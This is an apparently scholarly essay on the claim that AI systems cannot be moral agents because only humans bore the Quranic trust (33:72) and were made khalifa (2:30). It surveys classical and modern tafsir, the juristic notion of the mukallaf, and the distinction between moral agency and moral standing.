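# The Quranic trust and human vicegerency as arguments against AI moral agency

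## The two verses and the claim about machines

Some Muslim writers hold that no AI system can be a moral agent, meaning a being that can do right or wrong and answer for it. They argue that human beings bore a trust (amana) from God and that God made them khalifa (often translated "vicegerent") on earth. Since neither is true of machines, they conclude that machines are not moral agents. The trust and the word khalifa come from two verses of the Quran. Wan Ismail and Abdelaziz (2025), in *Al-Istikhlāf framework in the age of artificial intelligence*, start from the idea that human beings are khalifa. *Conscience after Code* draws on the trust, among other Quranic ideas, and concludes that AI may assist human judgement but cannot inherit moral authority.

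### The text and its setting

The verse about the trust is verse 72 of the Quran's chapter (sura) 33, cited as 33:72. In Abdel Haleem's translation, which ParallelQuran gives in *Verse 33:72 in Context*, God says, "We offered the Trust to the heavens, the earth, and the mountains". They refused it out of fear, and "mankind undertook it". The verse ends with the rebuke that human beings "have always been inept and foolish". It does not define the trust, and commentators have proposed meanings ranging from particular religious duties to reason.

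The verses on either side of 33:72 are fairly good evidence that the trust, whatever else it may be, is something a bearer can fail at and must answer for. In 33:71 God promises a great triumph to whoever obeys Him and His Messenger. In 33:73, the last verse of the sura, God will punish hypocrites and idolaters, men and women alike, and will pardon the believers. Ibn Kathir, a fourteenth-century commentator whose *Tafsir* is still widely used, holds that because the children of Adam took on the trust, God punishes those among them who betray it.

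The verse about the khalifa, 2:30, belongs to the story of Adam. God tells the angels, in Abdel Haleem's wording, "I am putting a successor on earth". They ask how He can put someone there who will do damage and shed blood, when they already praise Him. God answers, "I know things you do not." He then teaches Adam the names of things and commands the angels to bow to him. *Answering Divine Love*, an article on Islam and artificial superintelligence, presents the angels' question as the old question of what makes humans special, which returns now that a machine might surpass them in intelligence and power.

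English translations of both verses already interpret them. The website quran.is lists twenty-six English versions of 2:30, which translate khalifa as "successor", "deputy", "viceroy", "vicegerent", "substitute" and, in the version by al-Hilali and Khan, "generations after generations". The choice of word matters because a successor replaces someone who has gone, whereas a deputy acts for someone who is still in charge. In the verse on the trust, Muhammad Asad's translation, as given in Alim's *Surah 33. Al-Ahzab, Ayah 72*, adds "of reason and volition" in brackets after "the trust", a phrase that is not in the Arabic. A reader who relied on Asad alone might think that the Quran itself defines the trust as the mental capacities of a moral agent, and that the argument about machines therefore needs far fewer steps than it does.

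### Joining the verses

Liew points out in *Sunni Tafsīr Commentaries on the Qurʾanic Term Khalīfah* that the singular khalifa appears only twice in the Quran, in the story of Adam (2:30) and in 38:26, where God addresses David. Neither verse contains the word amana, the term for the trust in 33:72. Treating the trust and the office of khalifa as one thing is therefore an interpretation.

Many do so openly. Akram Nadwi, a contemporary Muslim scholar, writes in *The Meaning of “Indeed, We Offered the Trust to the Heavens and the Earth”* that the trust "signifies the responsibility of khilafah", and cites verse 2:30 in support. Khilafah, or vicegerency, is the doctrine that humans hold the earth as God's deputies and answer to Him for it. For Nadwi, both ideas imply voluntary obedience. In his account, the heavens, the earth and the mountains lacked the capacity for such obedience and declined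 the trust, while humans had the senses and intellect the task required and volunteered without understanding how serious it was.

This reading has some support, since each verse contrasts humanity with other creatures and gives it a charge that it may betray. But the scenes differ. In 33:72 God makes an offer, which some creatures decline and one accepts, whereas in 2:30 He announces an appointment without asking the appointee. The tone differs as well, and Nadwi asks why God should defend humanity in 2:30 and reproach it in 33:72. He answers that 2:30 concerns what humans may rise to, while 33:72 belongs to a passage that exposes hypocrites and idolaters. That is a reasonable way to reconcile the verses for someone who already believes that they have the same subject, but it does not show that they do.

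In one translation on quran.is, listed under the names Mohamed Ahmed and Samira, God places "a trustee" on earth in 2:30. That wording suggests a verbal link to the trust, although the Arabic words translated as "trustee" and "trust" have different roots.

### What tafsir is

Verse-by-verse commentary on the Quran is called tafsir, from an Arabic verb meaning to interpret or explain. The oldest surviving commentary dates from the mid-eighth century, more than a hundred years after Muhammad's death, and about 2,700 commentaries survive in manuscript. A commentator may explain a verse using other verses, reports of what Muhammad said (hadith), the opinions of his companions and the generation after them, the usage of old Arabic poetry, or the commentator's own reasoning. Most scholars rank these sources roughly in that order, and some distrust the commentator's own reasoning altogether.

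In his commentary on 33:72, Ibn Kathir lists what early authorities took the trust to be and names who reported each opinion from whom. He concludes that the opinions do not conflict, because they all amount to accepting commands and prohibitions, with reward for those who obey and punishment for those who do not.

Ibn Kathir's commentary carries weight, especially where it preserves a companion's view, but it is not scripture. Sunni Islam, the larger branch of the religion, has no office that fixes the meaning of a verse for all believers, so a Muslim can reject his reading without rejecting the verse. Readings have also changed over time. According to Liew, early commentators mostly took khalifa to mean humankind as the successor of earlier inhabitants of the earth, while several from the twelfth century onwards stressed Adam's role as khalifat Allah, "deputy of God", which was also a title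 of caliphs. An argument about AI based on these verses therefore depends on a particular reading of them, and is open to any dispute about that reading.

### Taklif and the mukallaf

Ibn Kathir's summary of the trust is close to a definition of taklif. Alaghbri (2020), in *The Epistemology and Ethics of Taklif*, quotes the *Encyclopaedia of Islam*, which defines taklif in its general sense as "an imposition on the part of God of obligations on his creatures". A being under taklif is called a mukallaf, and God rewards or punishes it for what it does. Mukallaf is the closest term in Islamic thought to "morally responsible agent".

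Not every human being is a mukallaf. *Religious Duty*, an entry in the Shia encyclopedia WikiShia, lists the general conditions as sanity, puberty and the ability to perform the duty, which excludes children and the insane. The prevailing view among jurists of the Twelver Shia, the largest Shia group, is that non-Muslims are also mukallaf, although some prominent jurists disagree.

Alaghbri studies five Sunni jurists of the Ashari school of theology, who lived between the tenth and fifteenth centuries, and finds that the conditions they stress are mostly mental. Al-Ghazali argues that taklif requires compliance, which requires an intention to comply, and that nobody can intend to comply without knowing what the act is and understanding the command. Al-Amidi adds that the hearer must grasp that the speech is a command or a prohibition, that reward and punishment attach to it, that it comes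 from God, and that one must obey Him. He writes that addressing such speech to someone without reason or comprehension is as impossible as addressing it to an inanimate object or a beast. Al-Baqillani holds that even a person who acts under coercion remains responsible, because that person still knows and intends the act.

Under these conditions, a computer is easily classed with al-Amidi's inanimate object, and the comparison depends on neither the trust nor the khalifa. But al-Amidi disqualifies the object because it cannot understand, and a new kind of being might in principle pass that test of capacity. The argument from the two verses aims at a firmer conclusion that would hold however capable machines became.

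The term "mukallaf" also differs from "moral agent" in one respect. The Ashari jurists held that obligations arise from God's address to the person and that unaided reason cannot discover them. Secular philosophers usually do not assume such an address when they speak of moral agents. So someone could grant that God has placed no AI system under taklif and still ask whether one might do wrong in the ordinary sense, for example by deceiving a patient with full understanding of what it was doing.

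### Agency and standing

Moral agency is easy to confuse with moral standing. A being has moral standing if others owe it consideration for its own sake, whether or not it can do right or wrong itself. An infant, for example, has standing without agency. An infant who pulls at a necklace until it breaks has done nothing wrong, but an adult who slaps the infant for it wrongs the infant, not just the parents.

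The bioethics chapter *Moral Status* holds that a being has moral status if moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and have them for that being's sake. A vandal who destroys a painting may wrong its owner but cannot wrong the painting. The chapter says newborns "surely have moral status", although its definition of a person excludes them. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same distinction between an "agent", which has responsibilities, and a "patient", which has rights, and it classes simple animals that feel pain as patients only.

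Islamic law has long made a similar distinction. Al-Zarkashi, one of Alaghbri's jurists, holds that if a child or an animal destroys something, the child's guardian or the animal's owner must replace it, since neither the child nor the animal is a mukallaf. But a child still has rights. Hanafi jurists, following the eleventh-century scholar al-Dabusi, separated the capacity to act from the capacity to have rights and obligations, and held that humans have the second from birth. This legal distinction does not match the moral one exactly, but it also guards against inferring that a being has no rights because it is not responsible for its actions. If the argument from the trust succeeds, it shows that AI systems are not responsible for what they do, but it does not settle whether anyone could wrong them.

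The argument does not rule out machines that are agents in a weaker sense. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reports the philosopher James Moor's scheme, in which a safe autopilot is an "implicit ethical agent" and a program that calculates the value of outcomes is an "explicit" one. Neither has to bear any responsibility, so the Muslim writers who appeal to the trust can accept both kinds of machine. They deny that a machine could be what Moor calls a full ethical agent, one that makes ethical judgements and can justify them, or at least that it could be answerable for those judgements.

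### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument is this:

1. The trust that humans bore in Quran 33:72 is moral responsibility: being subject to commands that one can obey or disobey, and answering to God for the result.
2. The khalifa of Quran 2:30 is God's deputy, who holds the earth on His behalf and answers to Him for it.
3. The trust and the deputyship belong to human beings only.
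4. An AI system is not a human being. It therefore has neither the trust nor the deputyship, and so it is not a moral agent.

The last step assumes that nothing can be a moral agent without the trust or the deputyship, though people who use the argument seldom say so. How plausible this is depends on what the trust is in step 1. If it is moral responsibility itself, then no being is responsible without it, but step 3 then amounts to the claim that only humans are responsible, which is most of what the argument was meant to prove. If the trust is something narrower, such as the duties of prayer and fasting that one early authority names, it is easier to believe that God gave it to humans alone, but a being without it might still be able to do wrong. Another problem for step 3 is that both verses recount events at the beginning of human history. Machines did not exist then, so they could not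 have refused the trust as the mountains did, and the verses' silence about them is weak evidence that they are excluded for good.

Muslim jurists have not settled the question either. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) describes engineers' work as stewardship (khilafa), but leaves it to scholars of fiqh (Islamic jurisprudence) to establish whether AI systems are mere tools or have features that call for new treatment.

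"What the trust in Quran 33:72 is" covers step 1, and "What khalifa means in Quran 2:30" covers step 2. "How the verses are used to deny that AI is a moral agent" presents step 4 in its defenders' words. Step 3 makes two claims, so it has two sections. "Whether the Quran gives the trust to humans alone" covers the claim about the trust, for which the jinn, unseen beings whom God also judges, are the difficult case. "Whether vicegerency is a status or a function" covers the claim about vicegerency. "AI as a tool of human stewardship" covers a practical question raised by step 4, which is who is responsible for a machine's acts if the machine is not. "What the argument establishes and what it leaves open" considers the four steps together.

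## What the trust in Quran 33:72 is

Commentators have disagreed about nearly every part of Quran 33:72, from the offer of the trust to the closing rebuke, which some translators render as "unjust and ignorant". In *Zemahşerî Tefsirinde Emanet Âyeti*, Coşkun (2016) examines how the twelfth-century commentator al-Zamakhshari read the verse. He points out that a commentator's view of what the trust is affects what "refused" and "bore" can mean, and that the reading of those verbs also affects what the trust can be.

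### What God offered

The oldest answers come from Muhammad's companions and the scholars who learned from them. Ibn Kathir reports two in his *Tafsir* from Ibn Abbas, a cousin of Muhammad and one of the most quoted early interpreters. One transmitter reported him as saying that the trust is obedience, and another that it is the obligatory duties (fara'id), a view shared by several scholars of the next generation. Qatada spoke of religion, duties and prescribed punishments. Zayd ibn Aslam named only prayer, fasting and the full washing (ghusl) that ends sexual impurity. Ubayy ibn Ka'b, another companion, said that part of the trust is a woman's charge of her own chastity.

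In the report about obedience, God tells Adam that the heavens, the earth and the mountains could not bear the trust, and asks whether he will take it. Adam asks what it involves. God replies that he will be rewarded if he does good and punished if he does evil, and Adam accepts. This conversation is not in the Quran, but it provides most of the support Ibn Kathir needs for his claim that the early explanations of the trust all amount to accepting commands that carry reward and punishment.

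The claim fits some of the answers. Ubayy speaks of "part" of the trust, so he treats chastity as an example, and Qatada's answer is a fuller description of the same thing. Zayd's three items sound more like a complete list, although one can also read them as examples. Other people cannot easily check whether someone has washed, fasted or stayed chaste, which may be why these authorities thought of these duties as a trust.

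"Obedience" fits Ibn Kathir's summary less neatly, because the summary requires the trust to be a duty to obey, and someone can have that duty without obeying. In his comments on 33:73, he counts hypocrites among those who took on the trust, which would be odd if the trust were obedience itself.

Ibn Kathir quotes a hadith under the verse that does not fit his own definition of the amana. Hudhayfa, a companion, reports Muhammad as saying that the amana lay deep in people's hearts before they learned of it from the Quran. Later, a man will go to sleep and lose it, keeping only a trace like an empty blister, and hardly anyone will deal honestly in trade. The man must lose something like honesty or faith, since nobody stops being answerable to God by falling asleep. The word need not have the same sense in the hadith as in 33:72, but Ibn Kathir introduces the hadith as a report about the amana.

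Ibn Kathir finds something that the early answers share, but only by defining the trust very broadly. He also reconciles only the answers he lists, and none of them is a mental power such as reason.

Other major commentators also mostly interpreted the trust in terms of duties. IslamQA, a website that answers questions about Islamic belief and law, quotes several of them. Al-Tabari, who died in 923, preferred the widest reading, on which the trust covers both religious obligations and whatever people entrust to one another, because he argued that God did not specify a particular kind of trust. Al-Qurtubi, in the thirteenth century, took it to be all the duties of the religion and called this the majority view. Coşkun lists Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, another leading Sunni commentator, among those who record the reading as duties. WikiShia's *Al-Amana Verse* explains the reasoning that people must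 comply with God's rulings just as they must return what others have entrusted to them. The Shia commentator al-Tabrisi agreed with the reading as duties, so it is not only a Sunni view.

Al-Tabari's reading has the advantage of keeping the everyday meaning of amana, something left in another person's care. But it is hard to see how a mountain could be offered the care of a neighbour's money. Al-Sa'di, whom IslamQA also quotes, reduces this difficulty by treating the return of people's property as one more thing that God commands, citing Quran 4:58.

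One early reading is hard to fit into any such merger. Al-Suddi, who died in the 740s, connected the verse with Adam's sons. In WikiShia's version, Adam had to travel to the Kaaba and wanted to leave Abel in the care of the heavens and the earth. They refused, so he left Abel with Cain, who killed him. The trust here is a person, Abel, and the unjust and ignorant man is Cain. Coşkun reports that al-Shawkani, a commentator who died in 1834, rejected this reading as unsound in language, transmission and logic. The reading also does not explain why 33:73 goes on to hypocrites and idolaters in general.

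### Whether the offer took place

According to the *Jalalayn*, a short fifteenth-century commentary, the mountains could understand God's offer because He "created in them the power of comprehension and speech" when He made it (Hadith Unlocked translation). The commentary says the trust He offered was prayer and other acts that bring reward when performed and punishment when neglected. Several earlier commentators had said much the same, and Coşkun adds that on this view God later took the understanding away.

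On this gloss, the mountains could briefly understand and speak, but they still did not come under the duties, because God let them decline. Comprehension therefore cannot be the trust, and it is not enough to make a creature bear the trust. This is also relevant to machines that can talk.

Al-Shanqiti, a twentieth-century commentator whom IslamQA quotes, also insists that the offer, the refusal and the fear really happened. He says that God created the heavens, the earth and the mountains with an understanding whose nature only God knows, and he does not describe it as a temporary gift. According to WikiShia, mystical commentators go further and take the verse as evidence that everything in the world is conscious.

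Those who took the offer literally had to explain how creatures could refuse God without sinning. Their usual answer, according to Coşkun, was that God gave the creatures a choice. If He had imposed the trust, His power would have made refusal impossible. In one of Ibn Abbas's reports, they hold back out of reverence, fearing they might not fulfil the obligations. *He Who Obeys Allah and His Apostle Achieves a Mighty Success*, part of a Shia commentary, contrasts this with Satan's prideful refusal to bow to Adam. WikiShia also mentions reports in which the creatures are willing to serve God but decline the liability, saying they can bear the trust if no reward or punishment comes with it.

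Some commentators avoided having mountains speak by supplying a missing word, so that God offered the trust to the *people* of the heavens, the earth and the mountains, usually meaning angels. *Quran 33:72 Surah Ahzab ayat 72 Tafsir Ibn Katheer in English*, a compilation of commentaries, includes a version of this reading from the *Tanwir al-Miqbas*, a work traditionally ascribed to Ibn Abbas. The nineteenth-century commentator al-Alusi thought the idea worthless. It fits the mountains poorly, since their inhabitants are not obviously angels.

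Al-Zamakhshari treated the scene as a figure of speech. He noted that Arabic is full of sayings in which animals and objects talk. In one, fat is asked where it is going and answers, to straighten what is crooked. The saying means that plumpness hides an animal's defects, and the dialogue makes the point memorable. On his reading, 33:72 likewise means that the burden on human beings is so heavy that the largest and strongest bodies God created would refuse it if He offered it to them. Al-Zamakhshari also considered the objection that a comparison must draw on familiar things, and nobody has seen a mountain refuse an offer. He replied that people can imagine hypothetical cases as readily as real ones.

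Coşkun also finds this reading among theologians of the Ashari and Maturidi schools, including al-Maturidi himself. These schools were rivals of the Mutazila, the rationalist school to which al-Zamakhshari belonged. Some supporters of the reading said the "offer" means that God made the heavens, the earth and the mountains unable to carry the trust.

Yusuf Ali, whose annotated English translation dates from the 1930s, supports reading 33:72 as a parable by citing Quran 59:21, which describes what would happen if God sent the Quran down on a mountain and calls such descriptions parables. This is decent evidence that the Quran uses mountains symbolically. But 59:21 is hypothetical, while in 33:72 God says that He made the offer, so the grammar gives the literal reading some support. The twentieth-century commentator Maududi left the matter open because people cannot know how God communicates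 with things that seem lifeless to them.

If God really offered the trust to the mountains, they lack it because they refused it. If the offer is a parable, they never had a choice, and the verse compares human nature with the nature of everything else. Reading the verse as a parable therefore fits the view that the trust is some power that humans have and mountains lack.

### What "bore" means

The refusal raises another problem for the view that the trust is obedience. If the heavens and the earth refused obedience in 33:72, they would be disobedient, yet elsewhere in the Quran everything in them submits to God (13:15 and 22:18), and in 41:11 they come to Him willingly. A commentator can reply that they refused only the kind of obedience that one chooses and can fail at. Al-Zamakhshari recorded a bolder solution, which reinterprets the verb "bore" (hamala).

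On this reading, to "bear" a trust is to betray it by keeping it when one ought to hand it over. Arabs said that debts "rode" a debtor, and a deposit likewise sits on its keeper's back until he returns it. The heavens, the earth and the mountains refused to bear the trust, meaning that they refused to withhold it. They gave God the obedience they were capable of by taking the forms He gave them. The human being, a rational creature fit for taklif, kept the trust instead of delivering it.

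On this reading, the heavens, the earth and the mountains become models of good faith, and "unjust and ignorant" describes a defaulter, so the punishment in 33:73 follows naturally. But it also means that the heavens, the earth and the mountains received the trust too, and honoured it while humans failed. Anyone who needs 33:72 to reserve the trust for humanity has to reject this reading.

Yusuf Ali describes a milder version, in which "bore" means something like "embezzled". The other creatures declined the trust for fear of betraying it, whereas humans accepted it and some betrayed it. He concludes that the result is the same as on the ordinary reading. That is fair for his version, because the mountains still decline, but not for al-Zamakhshari's.

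Al-Zajjaj and al-Maturidi had already recorded this reading in the tenth century, and al-Zamakhshari did not choose between it and the parable. They recorded it along with evidence from Quran 29:13 and 16:25, where the same verb describes people carrying the weight of their sins. Coşkun adds 20:111, where someone "carries" wrongdoing, and 24:54, where a related form refers to carrying a responsibility. He concludes that the verb's meaning depends on its object. To carry a sin is to be guilty of it, but to carry a trust could mean either to accept it or to betray it.

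The tenth-century lexicographer al-Azhari quoted an old line by the poet Bayhas, which warns that a man who keeps discharging one trust and carrying another will find that trusts weigh him down. Al-Azhari took "carrying another" to mean betraying another. In the fourteenth century, Abu Hayyan answered that it can just as well mean taking another on. Coşkun rightly sides with Abu Hayyan, since always having one more deposit to look after is reason enough to feel weighed down. The line therefore doesn't settle whether carrying a trust means betraying it. Al-Zamakhshari's closest parallels show that Arabic permits this sort of reversal, but they use a different verb, so they don't show that it occurs in this phrase.

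Al-Alusi thought this reading was plainly weak and found no support for it in the early reports. The ordinary meaning is linguistically more likely, and Yusuf Ali says most commentators adopt it. The reading al-Alusi criticized survives because it explains how the heavens can "refuse" and still obey.

Some Shia reports also take "bore" to mean "usurped". In *He Who Obeys Allah and His Apostle Achieves a Mighty Success*, the early commentator Ali ibn Ibrahim of Qum identifies the trust with the imamate, the leadership that Shia Muslims hold passed from Muhammad to Ali and then to Ali's descendants. In his reading, the heavens, the earth and the mountains were afraid to usurp it from its owner, but "man" was not. A report from the sixth imam, Ja'far al-Sadiq, describes this man as a hypocrite with many sins. On this interpretation, the bearer cannot represent humanity as a whole.

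### "Unjust and ignorant"

The Arabic adjectives, zalum and jahul, are intensive forms, closer to "very unjust" and "very ignorant". They are puzzling on the ordinary reading of "bore", because God seems to blame human beings for accepting what He offered them.

Coşkun collects several answers to the question of whom the verse means by "the human being". Tha'lab, a ninth-century grammarian, took the word to cover everyone. Others took it to mean Adam, which Ibn al-Jawzi, in the twelfth century, called the majority view. Al-Zajjaj restricted it to unbelievers and hypocrites, a view he attributed to the early scholar al-Hasan al-Basri. He argued that the next verse mentions such people, and that nobody could call the prophets very unjust and very ignorant. This reading removes the difficulty about blame but weakens the argument from the trust, since the verse would then describe how some people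 failed and not what makes humans different from other creatures.

Commentators who take the human being in the verse to be Adam usually soften the blame. According to the *Jalalayn*, he wronged only himself, by taking on a burden without knowing the responsibility it carried. This is hard to reconcile with the report in which Adam first asks what the trust involves and God tells him. If Adam knew the terms, his ignorance must concern something else. In Ibn Abbas's other report, he underestimated God's command, while Yusuf Ali holds that human beings misjudged their own powers.

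Other commentators deny that God blames anyone for accepting. *He Who Obeys Allah and His Apostle Achieves a Mighty Success* calls acceptance the greatest honour humans have and applies the two words to people who forget their rank. Maududi applies them to someone who lives carelessly, as if nobody would call him to account.

A few thinkers even find praise in the verse's description of humans as unjust and ignorant. According to *Explanation of the Divine Trust*, the seventeenth-century Shia philosopher Mulla Sadra and Tabataba'i, a leading Shia commentator of the twentieth century, treat human injustice and ignorance as the basis from which justice and knowledge can spread. Their reasoning seems to be that only a being that lacks justice and knowledge can acquire them. This is ingenious, but it is hard to read the words as a compliment when the next verse, 33:73, opens with punishment.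 The same article allows that, on another analysis, the words keep a sense of blame.

### Punishment and mercy

Verse 33:73 begins with a particle that can introduce either a purpose or a result. If it introduces a purpose, the verse means that God gave human beings the trust to punish some and pardon others. *He Who Obeys Allah and His Apostle Achieves a Mighty Success* treats it as introducing a result, in which some people became hypocrites, others idolaters and others believers, and each group met the consequence.

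The verse is also a good test of the narrower readings. Ibn Kathir's *Tafsir* explains that a hypocrite makes a show of faith and hides disbelief. Such a person may well pray and fast in public. If the trust were only prayer, fasting and washing, it would be unclear how the hypocrite had betrayed it, unless those acts already require sincere belief. Some commentators thought that the trust is belief in one God, or knowledge of Him, and this verse supports their reading.

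In 33:73, God pardons the believers, or "turns" to them in mercy, and the verse does not mention a reward. Even those who keep the trust apparently fall short of it in some respects. Since a person who fails in part still bears the trust, bearing it must mean being answerable for it.

### Duties, a capacity or a covenant

If the trust is a set of duties, a being bears the trust when God gives it commands. Most of the early reports support this reading, and so does the promise to the obedient in 33:71, just before God offers the trust. Al-Zamakhshari relied on that sequence when he identified the trust with obedience. But Coşkun notes that there is no direct evidence that Arabs of Muhammad's time used amana to mean obedience, so the argument for this reading depends on context.

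Ibn Ashur, a Tunisian commentator who died in 1973, raised a different objection. If the trust is revealed law, people whom no revelation reached did not bear it, yet the verse refers to "the human being" without qualification. He concluded that the trust must lie in human nature. Someone who thinks, as the Ashari jurists did, that obligations arise only when God addresses a person could accept that such people have no revealed duties. But then being human is not enough to bear the trust.

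Ibn Ashur's objection suggests that the trust is a capacity. Asad calls the classical explanations "laborious" and finds "reason" and "volition" the most convincing meanings, taking both from Edward Lane's nineteenth-century Arabic-English dictionary. By volition he means the ability to choose between courses of action, and so between good and evil. The reading of the trust as reason is much older than Lane. Coşkun finds it in al-Baydawi, a thirteenth-century commentator.

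Yusuf Ali offers a good argument for including choice in the trust. He observes that there is no trust unless the trustee has the power to use what he holds in ways the giver does not want. A mountain cannot betray God, because He made it stay firm. This explains why the bearer had to be a creature that could go wrong, but it does not show that the power to go wrong is itself the trust. A bank can trust a clerk with money only if he is able to steal it, but the bank is entrusting him with the money, not with the ability to steal.

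Al-Zamakhshari seems to have seen the relation this way. In the passage Coşkun quotes, reason makes the human being fit for taklif, and he then owes obedience. Asad himself has to add a step to the verse, because it would be strange to call anyone unjust merely for having reason. After "man took it up" he adds, on al-Zamakhshari's authority, that man then failed to live up to the responsibility that came with reason and free will.

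According to WikiShia, Tabataba'i takes the trust to be God's wilaya, or guardianship, a perfection that only humans have the potential to receive and that they reach through true belief and right action. *Explanation of the Divine Trust* reports that he and Mulla Sadra objected to earlier readings because a trust is something one keeps safe and returns to its owner. This counts against reading the trust as reason, since it is not clear how anyone would return reason. It counts less against reading the trust as duties, because Arabic uses the same verb for performing a duty and for returning a deposit.

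On all these versions of the capacity reading, a being has the trust because of what it can do. The offer is then almost certainly a parable, because a thing without a will cannot literally decline to have one. Yusuf Ali admits that saying the mountains refused already implies that they have a will.

A covenant needs two parties and an agreement. Yusuf Ali connects the trust with Quran 7:172, where God asks the descendants of Adam whether He is their Lord and they testify that He is. In Ibn Abbas's report, God and Adam also reach an agreement. God offers the trust, and Adam asks about the terms and accepts. Maududi thinks it possible that all humankind accepted the trust in an existence before this one. That would answer the objection that Adam's consent should not bind people who were not there.

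The wording of 33:72 only partly supports the covenant reading. Quran 33:7 calls God's agreement with the prophets a mithaq, the ordinary word for a covenant, but 33:72 does not use that word. Nor does 7:172 mention a refusal, or an offer to anyone other than Adam's descendants. Still, the covenant reading fits the verbs "offered" and "refused" better than the capacity reading can. It also means that ability is not enough, because a creature with every human power would stand outside the covenant until God made it an offer and it accepted. But the first to receive such an offer in 33:72 are the heavens, the earth and the mountains, none of them human.

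## What khalifa means in Quran 2:30

Many modern writers use 2:30 to explain what they believe human beings agreed to do when they accepted the trust from God. In that verse, God tells the angels that He is placing a khalifa on earth. These writers take khalifa to mean God's deputy, and the trust to be the deputy's responsibility. But most of the earliest commentators explained the word differently, and some scholars today reject the title "God's deputy" as disrespectful to Him.

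### The root and its uses

Khalifa comes from the Arabic root kh-l-f, which has to do with coming after. In LastProphet.info's interview *Animals in the Qur'an* (2015), Sarra Tlili, a scholar of Arabic and Islam at the University of Florida, gives the word's original senses as "successor", "follower" and "substitute". Islam and the Quran's *Is Human the Successor (Khalifa) of God?* quotes the eighth-century lexicographer al-Khalil ibn Ahmad, who defined a khalifa as a person who receives a predecessor's place and takes over his position. The word could therefore mean a permanent successor, like a son who inherits his father's shop, or a temporary substitute, like a son who minds the shop for a few weeks while his father, who still owns it, is away.

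The Quran uses the plural more often than the singular, and the plural usually clearly means "successors". In 7:69 the people of Ad are told that God made them successors after the people of Noah, and in 7:74 another people are told that they came after Ad. In 10:73 God drowns those who rejected Noah and makes the survivors in the ark their successors. Islam.wiki's *Is Man the Vicegerent of God?*, which restates a 1990 essay by the Sudanese philosopher Ja'far Sheikh Idris, relies heavily on such verses. The plural is less clear in 27:62, where God makes people successors "of the earth" without mentioning anyone before them, and Islam.wiki acknowledges that this could also mean stewardship.

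Of the two verses that use the singular khalifa, the one about David is easier to connect with government. In 38:26 God makes David a khalifa on earth and tells him to judge people justly and not to follow his desires. Islam and the Quran reads even this as succession, because David took over the kingdom from Talut, the biblical Saul. This reading can explain the order to judge, since a king's successor takes on a king's duties. A reader who prefers "deputy" can answer that God makes the appointment Himself and sets its terms, as a superior does for a deputy. The wording allows both readings, but in either case God is addressing one king, and extending his commission to everyone requires a further argument.

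Saleem, in *The Baseless Doctrine of Vicegerency of Man*, follows the Pakistani scholar Javed Ahmad Ghamidi in proposing a third sense of khalifa, "a person vested with power and authority". He argues that a word meaning someone's successor would need either the definite article or a noun naming the predecessor, and 2:30 has only "a khalifa". He also argues that the people of Ad cannot have taken over the position of Noah's people, because they lived centuries later and in another part of Arabia. As a parallel, he cites warith, "heir", which God applies to Himself in 15:23 and which Saleem thinks can only mean "owner" there.

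None of this is conclusive. A speaker can normally say "a successor" without naming the predecessor, and one people can succeed another after a gap. God may be an "heir" in 15:23 because He remains when everyone else has died, and the verse has just mentioned that He gives life and death. Still, words for a successor can come to mean an office, as "caliph" did, and Saleem's sense fits the angels' worry about bloodshed, which requires only a creature with power.

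### The first commentators

Wadad al-Qadi studied early explanations of the word in a 1988 article. According to Liew's summary, commentators such as Mujahid (d. 721), Muqatil ibn Sulayman (d. 767) and Sufyan al-Thawri (d. 777) generally took the khalifa of 2:30 to be Adam or humankind, who replaced the jinn or the angels on earth. They did not try hard to connect the word with the reigning caliph.

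Their restraint is fairly good evidence of what the word meant to them, because the rulers of the time would have welcomed the connection. Poets who praised the Umayyad caliphs (661–750) were already calling them "khalifa of God", as Tlili explains in the LastProphet.info interview. She thinks the poets probably meant "the khalifa whom God appointed". But the phrase could also mean "the successor of God", which is blasphemous because God never dies, so the milder sense of God's "representative" emerged. If Tlili is right, the sense "deputy" owes a good deal to the need to make a court title acceptable.

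The story about the jinn would explain how the angels could foresee bloodshed. Rabbani, a Muslim scholar who collects many of the older views in an answer about human vicegerency, quotes a report from Ibn Abbas that God expelled the jinn from the earth and settled Adam there in their place. In a fuller version, the jinn had shed blood and an army of angels drove them towards the seas. The site Islam and the Quran rejects a similar theory, in which other Adams lived before Adam, arguing that God would not have answered "I know what you do not know" if the angels had already seen how such creatures behaved. That does not follow, since God's answer may refer to something good in humans that the angels had not foreseen. The site suggests instead that the angels had been watching animals, and gives the example of two roosters, which will not share a coop.

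In another version, human generations replace one another, and the jinn are not involved. Ibn Kathir preferred this version, and Rabbani quotes his reason for thinking that God did not mean Adam alone. The angels ask why God would place on earth someone who sheds blood, which makes sense only if they have Adam's descendants in mind. This is a sound argument that the term covers Adam's descendants, but it doesn't establish whose khalifa humankind might be.

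Chauki Lazhar, a scholar at Qatar University who treats vicegerency as a function, objects that other creatures had generations before humans existed, so God would have had nothing to announce to the angels if khalifa meant only succession. The objection has some force against Ibn Kathir's version, but less against the version with the jinn, because there a new kind of creature takes over the earth.

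Early reports also support the reading "deputy". Rabbani quotes Ibn Adil, a later commentator from Damascus, who attributes to Ibn Mas'ud, one of Muhammad's companions, and to al-Suddi the view that God called Adam a khalifa because Adam was to carry out God's rulings among His creatures. Ibn Adil lists Ibn Abbas as a source for both this view and the story of the jinn. Ibn Abbas may have held both, or someone may have later attached his name to one of them. The reports describe a deputy's work but don't call Adam khalifat Allah, "deputy of God". Liew finds that this title entered commentaries on 2:30 only later.

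### From the caliph to Adam

In Liew's chronology, the change began with al-Tabari (d. 923), who explained that people call the supreme ruler a khalifa because he takes over the previous ruler's affairs. This still meant succeeding an earlier ruler, not God. But al-Tabari had explained the word in the language of government, and in the eleventh century al-Tha'labi, al-Mawardi and al-Wahidi reworked his explanation.

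From the twelfth century, al-Baghawi, Ibn al-Jawzi, Fakhr al-Din al-Razi and later al-Qurtubi stressed that Adam was khalifat Allah, who carries out God's rulings, commands and punishments. Theologians and some jurists, including al-Ghazali in a work of theology and al-Mawardi in his manual of government, defined a caliph by much the same duties. Liew argues in *The Caliphate of Adam* (2016) that Sunni scholars were systematizing the theory of the caliphate in this period, and that the commentators took their new vocabulary from it. The commentators therefore seem to have taken the caliph's title and applied it to Adam, although a believer might expect the reverse.

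Ibn Atiyya, an Andalusian commentator who died in 1147, objected most explicitly to reading khalifat Allah into the Quran. Al-Qurtubi, by contrast, went further than anyone before him. He called 2:30 "the basis for the appointment of an imam and a caliph" whom people must obey, and added a full legal discussion of the caliphate. Ibn Kathir copied a shortened version of this discussion about a century later, though he leaned towards the view that the khalifa is humankind in general.

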